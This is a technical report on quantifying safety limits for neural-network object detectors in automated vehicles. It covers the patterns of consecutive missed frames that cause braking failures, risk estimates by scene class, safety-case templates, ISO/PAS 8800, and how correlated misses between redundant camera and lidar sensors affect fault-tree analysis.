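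They first fitted the braking model to this vehicle and added its reaction delays. The fitted model gave a limit of seven missed frames. If the tracker has already found the stopped car, it can bridge another nine, so 16 consecutive misses should be safe.

They then intercepted the messages from the detector to the tracker and removed the stopped car from 23 to 27 consecutive frames. Each gap came at the most dangerous moment according to the model, and they ran each length 100 times. With 23 missed frames, the vehicle never hit the car. With 24, it hit the car in 17% of the runs, and with 27, in all of them.

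The model was conservative mainly because in it the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can whenever it loses the obstacle, while in the simulator it accelerated more gently. For Salay and colleagues' vehicle, the formula for the shortest dangerous interruption gives 0.48 seconds at full acceleration and 1.09 seconds if the vehicle coasts. At ten frames a second, the difference is about six frames, close to the seven-frame gap between 16 and 23.

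All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. The model had already shown that one long interruption is worse than several short ones with the same total duration, so there was no need to simulate scattered misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect that a search with random error sequences would have taken orders of magnitude more runs.

### What 100 runs can establish

A hundred runs without a collision at 23 misses show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a collision is below about 3%. If the true probability were p, the chance of seeing no collisions in 100 runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0295. A similar calculation shows that the true probability at 24 misses, measured as 17%, could be between 10% and 26%. To show that the risk at 23 misses is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 runs, or 19 days on the same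 computer.

The 3% bound applies only to approaches in which the detector misses 23 frames in a row at the tested moment. If that happens in one approach in a million, it adds at most three collisions per 100 million approaches. A weak bound can therefore be good enough when the error pattern is rare.

From these results, Czarnecki and Kuwajima set the detector's hazardous error pattern at 24 or more missed frames, in any order, among the 56 frames of a normal stop. The model's guarantee extends only to 16 misses, in any arrangement the model allows. For 17 to 23 misses, the argument relies on how gently this version of the software accelerated. An update that made the car speed up faster after losing an obstacle would lower the safe number of misses, even if the detector didn't change.

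The runs may also have missed the worst moment, because the model calculated that moment for full acceleration. By the formula, the worst moment for Salay and colleagues' vehicle comes when it is about 15 m from the stopped car at full acceleration, but more than 17 m away if it is coasting.

The tracker must also have found the car before braking has to begin. Salay and colleagues' vehicle travels at 11.11 m/s and starts to brake 34.7 m from the stopped car. At maximum braking it needs 21.6 m to stop. If the detector has not yet found the car, the vehicle covers the 13.1 m in between in just under 1.2 seconds, so 12 missed frames at the start are enough for a collision. A requirement that allows up to 23 misses therefore needs a second limit for late first detections.

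### One miss rate, very different risks

Suppose that a detector misses the stopped car in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of the pattern follows from the binomial distribution:

P(24 or more misses in 56 frames) = sum, for i from 24 to 56, of C(56, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁵⁶⁻ⁱ

The result is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly 2 in 10 billion approaches. If the detector instead recognises nine cars out of ten in every frame and never recognises the tenth, it still misses 10% of frames, but the probability of the pattern is 1 in 10.

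Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss at the next moment depends on whether the detector is missing the object now. A simple frame-by-frame version has two parameters, the overall miss rate and the average length m of a run of misses. For a 10% miss rate, the probability of a miss is 1 − 1/m after a miss and 1/(9m) after a detection.

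| How the 10% arises | Probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Markov chain, average run of 3 frames | 0.26%, or 1 approach in 390 |
| Markov chain, average run of 10 frames | 5.3%, or 1 approach in 19 |
| One car in ten missed throughout | 10%, or 1 approach in 10 |

An average run of only three frames multiplies the probability by about 15 million. Many of the sequences in that row would be harmless because the tracker bridges short gaps, but the pattern includes them all.

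Every row of this table has the same average accuracy score. The score can also improve while the risk of collision barely changes. If half of a detector's misses are isolated frames and the other half come from cars it never recognises, removing all the isolated misses halves the miss rate but prevents almost no collisions.

Converting such a score into a failure rate per hour makes the problem harder to see. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, took a published accuracy of 99.16% for pedestrian detection over 8,000 frames, which is 267 seconds of video. They calculated

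λ = −ln(0.9916) / 267 s = 0.114 failures per hour

This formula treats 99.16% as the probability of no failure in the full 267 seconds. If 99.16% is instead the share of frames that were correct, about 67 frames were wrong, or roughly 900 an hour. Neither figure gives the rate of dangerous errors. The 67 frames could be isolated misses that a tracker would fill in, or a single gap of 2.2 seconds.

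### How errors cluster in recent measurements

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, modelled how long a perception system overlooks a hazard before it finally detects it. They took the rates at which these periods end from their earlier work with public driving data, and assumed that a period is equally likely to end at any moment. Under that assumption, the rates also give the share of periods that would exceed the 1.97-second limit of the braking example:

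| Driving condition | Average time overlooked | Share longer than 1.97 s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15 m/s, between intersections | 0.8 s | 9% |
| Above 15 m/s, at an intersection | 1.6 s | 29% |
| Slower, between intersections | 1.6 s | 29% |
| Slower, at an intersection | 2.9 s | 51% |

At ten frames a second, these averages correspond to runs of 8 to 29 missed frames, so the misses are far from independent. The last column is only an illustration, since the limit is for a different vehicle. Assuming a constant chance of recovery may also be too optimistic, because it leaves out objects that the detector never recognises.

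Long errors also occurred in a test of software that recognises roadworks. In *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), the software switched on its advisory an average of 81 frames (2.7 seconds) too early or too late, but the median error was 39 frames (1.3 seconds). A few very long errors account for the difference. Recognising roadworks is a different task from detecting a stopped car, and the figures combine early and late warnings, so they do not give a run length for the braking example.

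Some clusters of errors begin outside the neural network. *ADPerf* (2025) investigated a driving system that dropped more frames as processing slowed. If an obstacle went undetected for more than a second, the tracker treated it as gone. When the obstacle reappeared, the system had no record of its movement and predicted its path badly. The vehicle then replanned so often that it froze. Engineers who test the detector on stored frames, one at a time, will not see such a gap.

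*TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor that uses a detector's internal signals to warn when the detector is probably missing an object. At a setting that caught 95% of the misses, using eight frames instead of one lowered the monitor's false alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%. Earlier frames carry some information about present misses, as one would expect if misses persist, but the gain is too small for the monitor to replace a limit on the detector's errors. At a setting that caught 99% of the misses, every version gave false alarms in 92% to 95% of the cases where nothing was wrong.

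Many errors have little effect on the vehicle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* found that 65% to 93% of errors on the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 fell below the chosen thresholds for speed loss, braking or evasive steering. The percentages depend on those thresholds, but they show that a total error count is a poor measure of danger.

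### Estimating the rate for each class of scene

Even the probability of a pattern is not a single number for one detector, because it differs between a clear afternoon and a wet night. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore divide the expected scenes into classes by properties such as the type and pose of the other vehicle, the road layout and the weather. Engineers use recordings, possibly with synthetic data added, to estimate the probability of the pattern in each class. They multiply it by how often the vehicle meets that class, then add the results:

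rate of the pattern = sum over all classes of P(pattern in the class) × rate of approaches in the class

Here is an example with invented numbers for a vehicle that approaches a stopped car twice an hour:

| Scene class | Approaches per hour | Probability of the pattern | Patterns per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 1.4 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dry, night | 0.44 | 1 in 2 million | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
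| Rain | 0.16 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 2 | | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Approaches in rain make up 8% of all approaches and account for about 80% of the risk. If the total risk exceeds the limit, the manufacturer can improve the detector, make the rest of the system more tolerant of detector errors (for instance with a larger safety margin), or stop the vehicle from driving in rain.

The classes should also reflect how the vehicle drives. In Popov and colleagues' model, the same probability of overlooking a hazard contributes more to serious accidents between intersections than at them. For minor accidents at low speed, it contributes more at intersections.

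#### A worked case with a lidar detector

Salay and colleagues did this kind of calculation with real test results from PointPillars, a neural network for lidar data, on the public KITTI dataset, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. For their vehicle, the dangerous pattern was 14 or more misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. They distinguished crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, from ordinary ones.

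| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of the pattern at that upper limit | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 1 × 10⁻⁴, or one approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. They contribute so much because their sample is small, which leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. With the same miss rate in 1,479 crowded frames, the probability in the fourth row would fall from 2.06 × 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The developers therefore have reason to collect more crowded scenes before they try to improve the detector.

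The margin for crowded scenes is still too narrow because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for a miss rate based on only three missed frames. An exact binomial limit at the same confidence level is about 15%. Using this limit raises the probability of the pattern in crowded scenes to about 3.6% and the total probability to roughly one in 640 approaches.

Even the original total is far from an acceptable accident rate. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car every 500 m, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h, and treated every occurrence of the pattern as a collision. That gives one collision in about 125 hours. Popov and colleagues put the rate for an average human driver in Germany at about one accident in 100,000 hours. Salay and colleagues' two assumptions are pessimistic, so the true rate could be much lower, but the calculation cannot show that it is.

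*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a later application, left out the error pattern and counted every car missed in a single frame as a collision. It used a camera detector and the public BDD100K images. With a miss rate of about 23%, the calculated collision rate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which would mean 18 collisions an hour at ten frames a second. According to the same paper, however, it takes 14 missed frames to cause a crash.

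#### Independence between frames

Salay and colleagues used the binomial formula to calculate the probability of 14 misses from the rate of single misses. They concede that this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. If the detector never recognised one car in 10,000, that alone would add as much risk as their total. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. Whether an error repeats also depends on its cause. Rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a highly reflective car body causes the same problem in every frame.

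Engineers could avoid the assumption by counting patterns directly, but they would need far more data. To support a limit of one pattern in 20 million approaches with 95% confidence, they would have to observe 60 million approaches without the pattern occurring. At two approaches an hour, that is 30 million hours of driving. With a Markov chain, engineers can estimate the length of typical runs from ordinary recordings, but the prediction for very long runs depends on the chain being the right model. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* acknowledges that its rates may change with weather, traffic and light.

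Dependence between frames also reduces the information in a test set. In the Markov chain with a 10% miss rate and an average run of ten misses, 17 consecutive frames carry about as much information on the miss rate as one independent frame. A confidence limit that treats every frame as an independent test is therefore too optimistic. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, acknowledges that its frame-by-frame evaluation overstates the evidence for this reason. Its results for rain come from only 24 recorded scenes in nuScenes, and even separate scenes may not be independent if they come from the same drive.

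### Leaving triggering conditions unidentified

The calculation by scene class shows why Czarnecki and Kuwajima do not need triggering conditions. If the test data match the scenes the vehicle will meet, the measured rate already includes the effect of every trigger, known or unknown.

The argument is statistically sound, but it depends heavily on that match. Suppose that a detector never recognises car transporters, and that one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is a car transporter. A test with 500 approaches has a 61% chance of including no transporters. If the operator later moves the automated vehicles to a district near a car factory, where the share is one in 50, the risk from transporters rises 20-fold. An engineer who knew the trigger would expect this increase, but could not predict it from the average rate for "dry, daylight" alone.

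It is also harder to keep the vehicle away from a dangerous condition that nobody has identified. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of common triggers can help engineers choose scene classes and test data. They also consider it practical in some cases to measure a trigger's statistical effect, for example by adding artificial rain to recordings and observing how the error rate changes. An engineer who follows their method would therefore still look for triggers, but the safety argument would not fail if some remained unexplained.

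*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows the use and limits of such knowledge. An algorithm sorted the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and linked two of the groups to unreliable detection. One contained dark images of city streets on clear nights. The other contained overcast city streets in daylight, with particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness that a person would hardly recognise as a driving condition. Excluding both groups left 87% of the validation images within the permitted conditions. When the algorithm was also used as a warning system within these conditions, it caught none of the remaining dangerous misses and raised a needless alarm in about 3% of the images.

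### Fitting the limits into a safety case

A manufacturer has to connect the detector's test results with the claim that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues developed a template for this part of a safety case, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Each claim in it sets an upper bound on a probability, and a formula connects it to the claims below. In outline, the template looks like this:

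```
Collisions caused by detector errors stay below a limit
├─ Collisions outside the listed patterns stay below a limit
└─ For each pattern, the product of three bounds:
   ├─ how often the driving scenario occurs
   ├─ how likely a collision is once the pattern occurs
   └─ how likely the pattern is in that scenario
      └─ For each scene class, the product of two bounds:
         ├─ how often the class occurs
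         └─ how likely the pattern is in the class
            └─ miss rate in single frames, from tests
```

Every claim above the lowest level is deduced from the claims below it, so the only uncertainty is in the evidence. A reviewer can therefore see which numbers come from tests and which from traffic data. For each pattern, the template also requires a claim that no other sequence of errors can cause a collision in that scenario. The backward analysis of the planner and tracker provides the evidence for this claim.

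The bound on collisions outside the listed patterns is harder to support. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on the 0.6% of reported light-vehicle crashes that a US catalogue of pre-crash situations does not cover. However, the catalogue describes crashes involving human drivers. An automated vehicle may crash in situations that people handle easily, so the uncovered share could be larger.

Engineers can use the template to divide an acceptable collision rate among scenarios and scene classes until each class has its own limit. They can also use it to calculate an upper bound on the collision rate from test results and see which class contributes most. Developers retrain neural networks often, but retraining the detector changes only the miss rates at the bottom of the template, and software can then recalculate everything above them.

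Czarnecki and Kuwajima extended the template to the whole vehicle. The claims about the vehicle draw on the braking patterns and Clause 6 of ISO 21448. The claims about the driving system and how the detector fits into it draw on the backward analysis and Clause 7. The claims about the detector itself come under ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers repeat the argument for each severity, with a separate limit each time. The template adds up the failures of different components, so a design that relies on redundant sensors needs a separate model of their joint failures.

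### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the AI component

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 for use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models and the overall AI system, but conventional code inside an AI system still comes under ISO 26262. If engineers treat the detector as an AI system that includes a conventional program for preparing lidar data, they would therefore assess the neural network under ISO/PAS 8800 and the program under ISO 26262.

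*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for an AI component's safety requirements:

- its functional requirements
- the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have assigned to it
- a definition of the inputs it will receive
- the safety properties it should have
- safety analyses of the AI system
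- insufficiencies that appear in operation

A limit on an error pattern belongs to the second item, and the scene classes help define the inputs. For the WISE-ADS vehicle, one such requirement could read: "In rain, the detector may miss a stopped car in 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames on at most one approach in a million." The one in a million is invented, and a real project would derive it from the acceptable collision rate.

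The remaining work is to gather evidence for such a requirement. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a life cycle in which developers check the quality and coverage of training and test data, monitor the component while it runs, and use data from the road. Road data are especially useful for studying error patterns because a large fleet can record long runs of misses that are too rare to appear in a test set.

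ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not achieve this breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. MoSAFE provides one for braking behind a stopped car, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the work for every relevant scenario.

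*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the standards it compares. The paper lists redundancy, robustness testing and additional training data among the recommended measures, but concludes that even together, the standards do not cover all the limitations of neural networks.

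## When several components are wrong at once

A limit such as 19 missed frames out of 150 covers one kind of error and assumes that everything else works, including the vehicle's measurement of its own speed. As a real vehicle approaches a stopped car, its planner may lose track of the car and also receive a wrong speed, or two sensors may miss the car at the same time. The fault tree then needs several branches, and its limits and probabilities depend on how the errors combine.

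### From a chain to a tree

MoSAFE's braking example is a chain in which detector misses cause tracker misses, which interrupt braking. The planner also has a second input, the measured speed, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend the example to include it. The planner calculates the required braking as v² / (2(d − 5)), so a speed reading that is too low makes the vehicle brake too weakly. If the reading is too low by a fraction s, the required braking falls by the fraction

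1 − (1 − s)²

A speed reading that is 10% too low therefore reduces the braking by 19%. Hazardous braking now has two possible causes, each with its own causes below it, so the chain becomes a tree.

The tree becomes a graph if components share an input. For example, the tracker might use the measured speed to predict where a stationary car should appear in the next frame. A single speed error could then make the tracker lose the car and the planner brake too weakly. An analyst can draw the error once with two arrows leaving it, or draw it twice and label both boxes as the same event.

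When the same fault appears in two boxes under an AND gate, treating the boxes as separate events can greatly underestimate the probability of failure. For example, a system might fail only if both of its channels fail. Each channel has its own fault with probability 0.001, and a shared fault, also with probability 0.001, disables both. Each channel then fails with a probability of about 0.002, and multiplying the two gives 0.000004. But the shared fault alone has a probability of 0.001, which is 250 times as high.

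### The three cases

Czarnecki and Kuwajima set a tolerance for the speed error and a limit for the tracker misses. They then divide hazardous braking into three cases that cannot occur together:

```
Hazardous braking
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Tracker misses reach their limit
   │  └─ Speed error is within its tolerance
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Tracker misses stay below their limit
   │  └─ Speed error exceeds its tolerance
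   └─ AND
      ├─ Tracker misses reach their limit
      └─ Speed error exceeds its tolerance
```

Because the cases are exclusive, the analyst can add their probabilities without counting any approach twice. The tree leaves out the combination in which both errors stay within bounds, so that combination has to be safe. It is safe only if the engineers calculate each error's limit assuming the worst tolerated value of the other error.

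The original limit of 19 interrupted steps assumes correct braking whenever braking is not interrupted. If the speed reading is too low, the vehicle starts to brake later and is closer to the stopped car when it has slowed to a given speed. An interruption then leaves less room to recover. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that engineers must recompute the limits for this later braking, but give no new values. Extending the earlier reconstruction of their motion model gives the following results, with the speed reading too low throughout the approach:

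| Speed reading too low by | Reduction in required braking | Shortest interruption that causes contact | Dangerous number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.97 s | 19 or more |
| 7.3% | 14% | 1.56 s | 15 or more |
| 16% | 30% | 1.10 s | 10 or more |
| 29% | 50% | 0.56 s | 5 or more |

A speed reading that is 29% too low is harmless by itself in this scenario, because the vehicle still stops within the 5 m gap. An engineer who calculated the two limits separately might therefore accept that error together with 18 interrupted steps, even though 5 interrupted steps are enough to cause a collision when the speed reading is that low.

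A larger tolerance for the speed sensor makes the requirement on the object detector stricter. Measuring a vehicle's speed to within a few per cent is probably much easier than detecting every stopped car, so a small tolerance for the speed sensor makes sense.

The tree also counts some harmless approaches as dangerous. With a tolerance of 7.3%, a speed reading 8% too low falls into the second case even if the tracker never misses the car.

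#### More than two inputs

If each of n inputs can be within or outside its bounds, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Only the one with every input within bounds is safe, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 cases for the tree. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention an overestimated distance as a possible third error, which would give 7 cases. Five inputs give 31 cases, and ten give 1,023.

If larger errors are never safer than smaller ones, the engineers can choose one tolerance per input and check that the vehicle remains safe with every error at its tolerance, instead of analysing the vehicle's motion separately for every case. Each added input makes this check harder to pass. The check is also pessimistic about errors that cancel, such as a speed reading that is too high combined with a distance reading that is too long.

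### Adding up the cases

Let H be the probability that tracker misses reach their limit during an approach, and O the probability that the speed error exceeds its tolerance. If the two are independent, H = 0.0001 and O = 0.0002 give:

| Case | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Too many misses only | H(1 − O) | 0.00009998 |
| Speed error too large only | (1 − H)O | 0.00019998 |
| Both | HO | 0.00000002 |
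| Total | H + O − HO | 0.00029998 |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima drop the double failure and round 1 − H and 1 − O to 1, which is standard practice in fault tree analysis. This gives H + O = 0.0003, which is too high by one part in 15,000. For five inputs, the same simplification replaces 31 cases with a sum of five probabilities.

They justify this step by saying that missed detections and speed errors are independent in their system. The upper bound does not need that assumption. For any two events,

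P(H or O) = H + O − P(both)

and P(both) cannot be negative, so H + O is never too low. If every approach with too many misses also had an excessive speed error, the true probability would be only 0.0002. Dependence can still affect how severe the collisions are, because a vehicle that loses the car and also underestimates its own speed may hit the car harder.

### Why redundant sensors are different

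When sensors are redundant, the analyst cannot drop P(both), the probability that both miss an object. If a vehicle fails to detect a stopped car only when its camera and lidar both miss it, P(both) is the probability of the top event.

If a camera and a lidar each miss a car with probability 0.001, and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is one in a million. If 5% of the camera's misses coincide with lidar misses, the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which is 50 times higher. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can only use the smaller of the two miss probabilities, 0.001, as an upper bound on the joint probability, and so can't assume that the second sensor reduces the risk. The same arithmetic applies to redundant computers.

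The sensors do not have to affect each other for their misses to coincide. Here is an example with invented numbers in which fog is present on 1% of approaches:

| | Share of approaches | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| No fog | 99% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.000025% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |

Within each row, the sensors fail independently. Their average miss rates are still 0.001, but the average joint rate is 25 times the product of those averages. An analyst can avoid the error of multiplying averages by multiplying the rates within each class of scene before averaging. This works only for shared conditions that the classes separate.

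Other common causes lie inside the vehicle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults, has a category for faults that interact. A cracked lens can let in moisture, and the crack and condensation together scatter light. Unsynchronized frames can combine with delayed radar echoes to produce duplicate objects. An AND gate that multiplies the rates of cracks and condensation would be wrong, because a crack makes condensation more likely.

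According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers can often prevent common causes of hardware and software faults by technical means that keep components from interfering with each other. Sensors that work on different physical principles reduce the shared influences behind performance insufficiencies but do not remove them. According to the paper, tracking quality and injury severity can also be dependent, which raises the overall risk. Motorcycles may be an example, since they are small and protect their riders poorly.

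#### Voting among three sensors

Berk (2017) studied sensor dependence with a simple majority vote, in which perception fails if more than half of the sensors make an unacceptable error. Berk found that test drives can feasibly establish the reliability of such a system if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent.

Dependence between sensor failures has to be weak, because even a rare shared cause can produce more failures than independent misses do. If three independent sensors each have a miss probability of 0.001, a majority vote fails about three times in a million. A condition that blinds all three with a probability of 0.00005 adds 50 failures in a million. Accepting a report from any one sensor would reduce the independent failures to one in a billion but leave those 50 in place.

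### How often camera and lidar miss the same object

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar errors can be treated as nearly independent. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both sensors, but argues that they cause different mistakes. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a nonexistent one because particles in the air reflect its light. If engineers count misses and false objects separately, the errors should remain approximately independent.

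Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data with which to check this for misses. They ran a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar-only detector (TransFusion-L) on the same scenes from nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. Their counts give these figures:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
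|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

The correlation is 0 if the detectors' misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same objects. Distance explains some of the overall dependence, since both detectors miss distant objects more often. But within every distance band, both detectors missed the same object more often than independence would predict. Within 10 m, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, compared with 13% of those the camera detector had found.

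Adding the lidar to the camera still reduces the share of objects missed within 10 m from 18.7% to 5.2%, a factor of 3.6. If the two sensors missed objects independently, the factor would have been 6.4. The sensors also have different strengths. For example, 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

These miss rates are too high to apply to a stopped car straight ahead, because the annotated objects include small and partly hidden ones in every direction, and an inaccurate position could count as a miss. Cao and colleagues also note that the percentages depend on the choice of detectors. They did not analyse weather, so their data cannot be used to test the argument about fog. The data do show that camera and lidar misses coincide for reasons missing from the 2017 argument, such as distance.

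### Correlation matters more when errors are rare

The excess in the table looks modest, at less than a factor of two in every distance band. It would be a mistake to carry that factor over to a much better detector. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, give a formula for two systems that each fail with a small probability p and whose errors have correlation ρ:

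P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If two components each fail with probability p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes a joint failure 11 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. If the correlation of 0.16 measured within 10 m still held at that failure rate, the factor would be about 160. Errors might be less correlated in better sensors, but engineers would have to measure that.

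#### Separately trained networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or photographs. They varied whether the two networks shared their training data, their architecture and the method of setting their initial values:

| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Different training data | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

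Changing the architecture or the initial values made almost no difference. When everything differed, the letter networks were each wrong about 10% of the time. The correlation of 0.58 between their errors implies that both were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent.

The researchers also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. If difficult images explained the whole correlation, it should have disappeared within each group. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to roughly 0.25 for networks with different training data. In the most confident groups, it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. A vehicle that relies on the networks' confidence to detect errors would get little warning of these shared mistakes.

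Training the networks with a strong penalty for shared mistakes reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but also reduced average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%.

Different views of the same object helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.24, and all five were wrong on about 3% of the digits. Multiplying their individual error rates, as if the errors were independent, gives about 0.1%, so even this correlation made a joint failure about 30 times as likely. The images are far simpler than road scenes, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not transfer directly to camera, lidar and radar.

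#### Proving that the correlation is low

Redundancy is attractive partly because it seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the joint failure probability has to be below one in a million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials of the whole system without a failure. If two networks are known to fail independently, it is enough to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 trials, which takes about 3,700 trials per network.

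But the engineers must also show that the correlation is no more than about 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes roughly as many trials as the direct test, so the saving disappears. Redundancy can still make a vehicle safer, but engineers can use it to shorten the tests only if they have evidence from another source, such as an analysis of shared causes.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that the value of diverse designs depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical. If one detector reports a lorry and the other a bridge, the vehicle can detect the disagreement and slow down, but if both wrongly report an empty road, there is no disagreement to detect. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics that compare the results of a group of object detectors object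 by object, which gives engineers more detail than a judgement on the whole image.

### Limits on several sensors together

An AND gate is unsuitable for combining two error patterns, even with correct probabilities, because it ignores whether the errors overlap in time. If the camera misses the stopped car in frames 1 to 20 and the lidar misses it in frames 21 to 40, both exceed a 19-frame limit, so the gate outputs a failure. But a system that accepts a detection from either sensor still detects the car in every frame.

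Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose a single pattern defined over both inputs for such cases, though they do not work out an example. Let C be the set of frames in which the camera misses the car and L the set in which the lidar misses it. If either detection is enough, the system loses the car only in the frames that belong to both sets, and the dangerous pattern is

|C ∩ L| ≥ 19

If the system requires both sensors to agree, it loses the car in every frame that belongs to at least one set, and the pattern is

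|C ∪ L| ≥ 19

The table compares the AND gate with these two designs:

| Camera misses frames | Lidar misses frames | Does the AND gate report danger? | Frames lost if either detection is enough | Frames lost if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 21–40 | yes | 0 | 40 |
| 1–20 | 1–20 | yes | 20 | 20 |
| 1–10 | 11–20 | no | 0 | 20 |

The AND gate is an over-approximation for the design that accepts either detection. It includes every dangerous sequence, because if both sensors miss the car in the same 19 frames, each has missed it in at least 19. The gate is unsafe for the design that needs agreement, because it can leave out dangerous sequences. In the last row, for example, neither sensor reaches its limit, but the system misses the car for 20 frames.

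The over-approximation can be large. Suppose each sensor misses one run of 25 frames in one approach out of 1,000, at a random time within the 150 frames. If the runs are independent, both sensors have a run in the same approach once per million approaches, and the AND gate classes all of these approaches as dangerous. The runs overlap by at least 19 frames in only about a tenth of them. A common cause such as spray from a lorry would remove most of this difference, because it would start both runs at about the same time.

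The trackers can change the pattern again. A system might give each sensor its own tracker, which reports an object only after three detections in a row. If the camera finds the car only in odd frames and the lidar only in even ones, neither tracker ever reports it. One detector or the other finds the car in every frame, so |C ∩ L| is zero, but the vehicle does not brake. Engineers therefore have to derive the joint pattern from how the system combines its sensors.

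#### What joint patterns cost

A joint pattern of hits and misses for two sensors is harder to specify than a separate pattern for each. Over 150 frames, two sensors have about 10⁹⁰ possible joint sequences, the square of the number for one sensor. Counting the frames that both sensors miss keeps the number of possibilities manageable, but only if their frames line up in time, so a camera and a lidar with different frame rates need a common time scale.

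Having to measure |C ∩ L| also weakens one of MoSAFE's main advantages, that a supplier can test a component without knowing the rest of the system. The camera supplier can measure |C| and the lidar supplier |L|, but neither can measure |C ∩ L| alone, because that requires recordings from both sensors on the same approaches.

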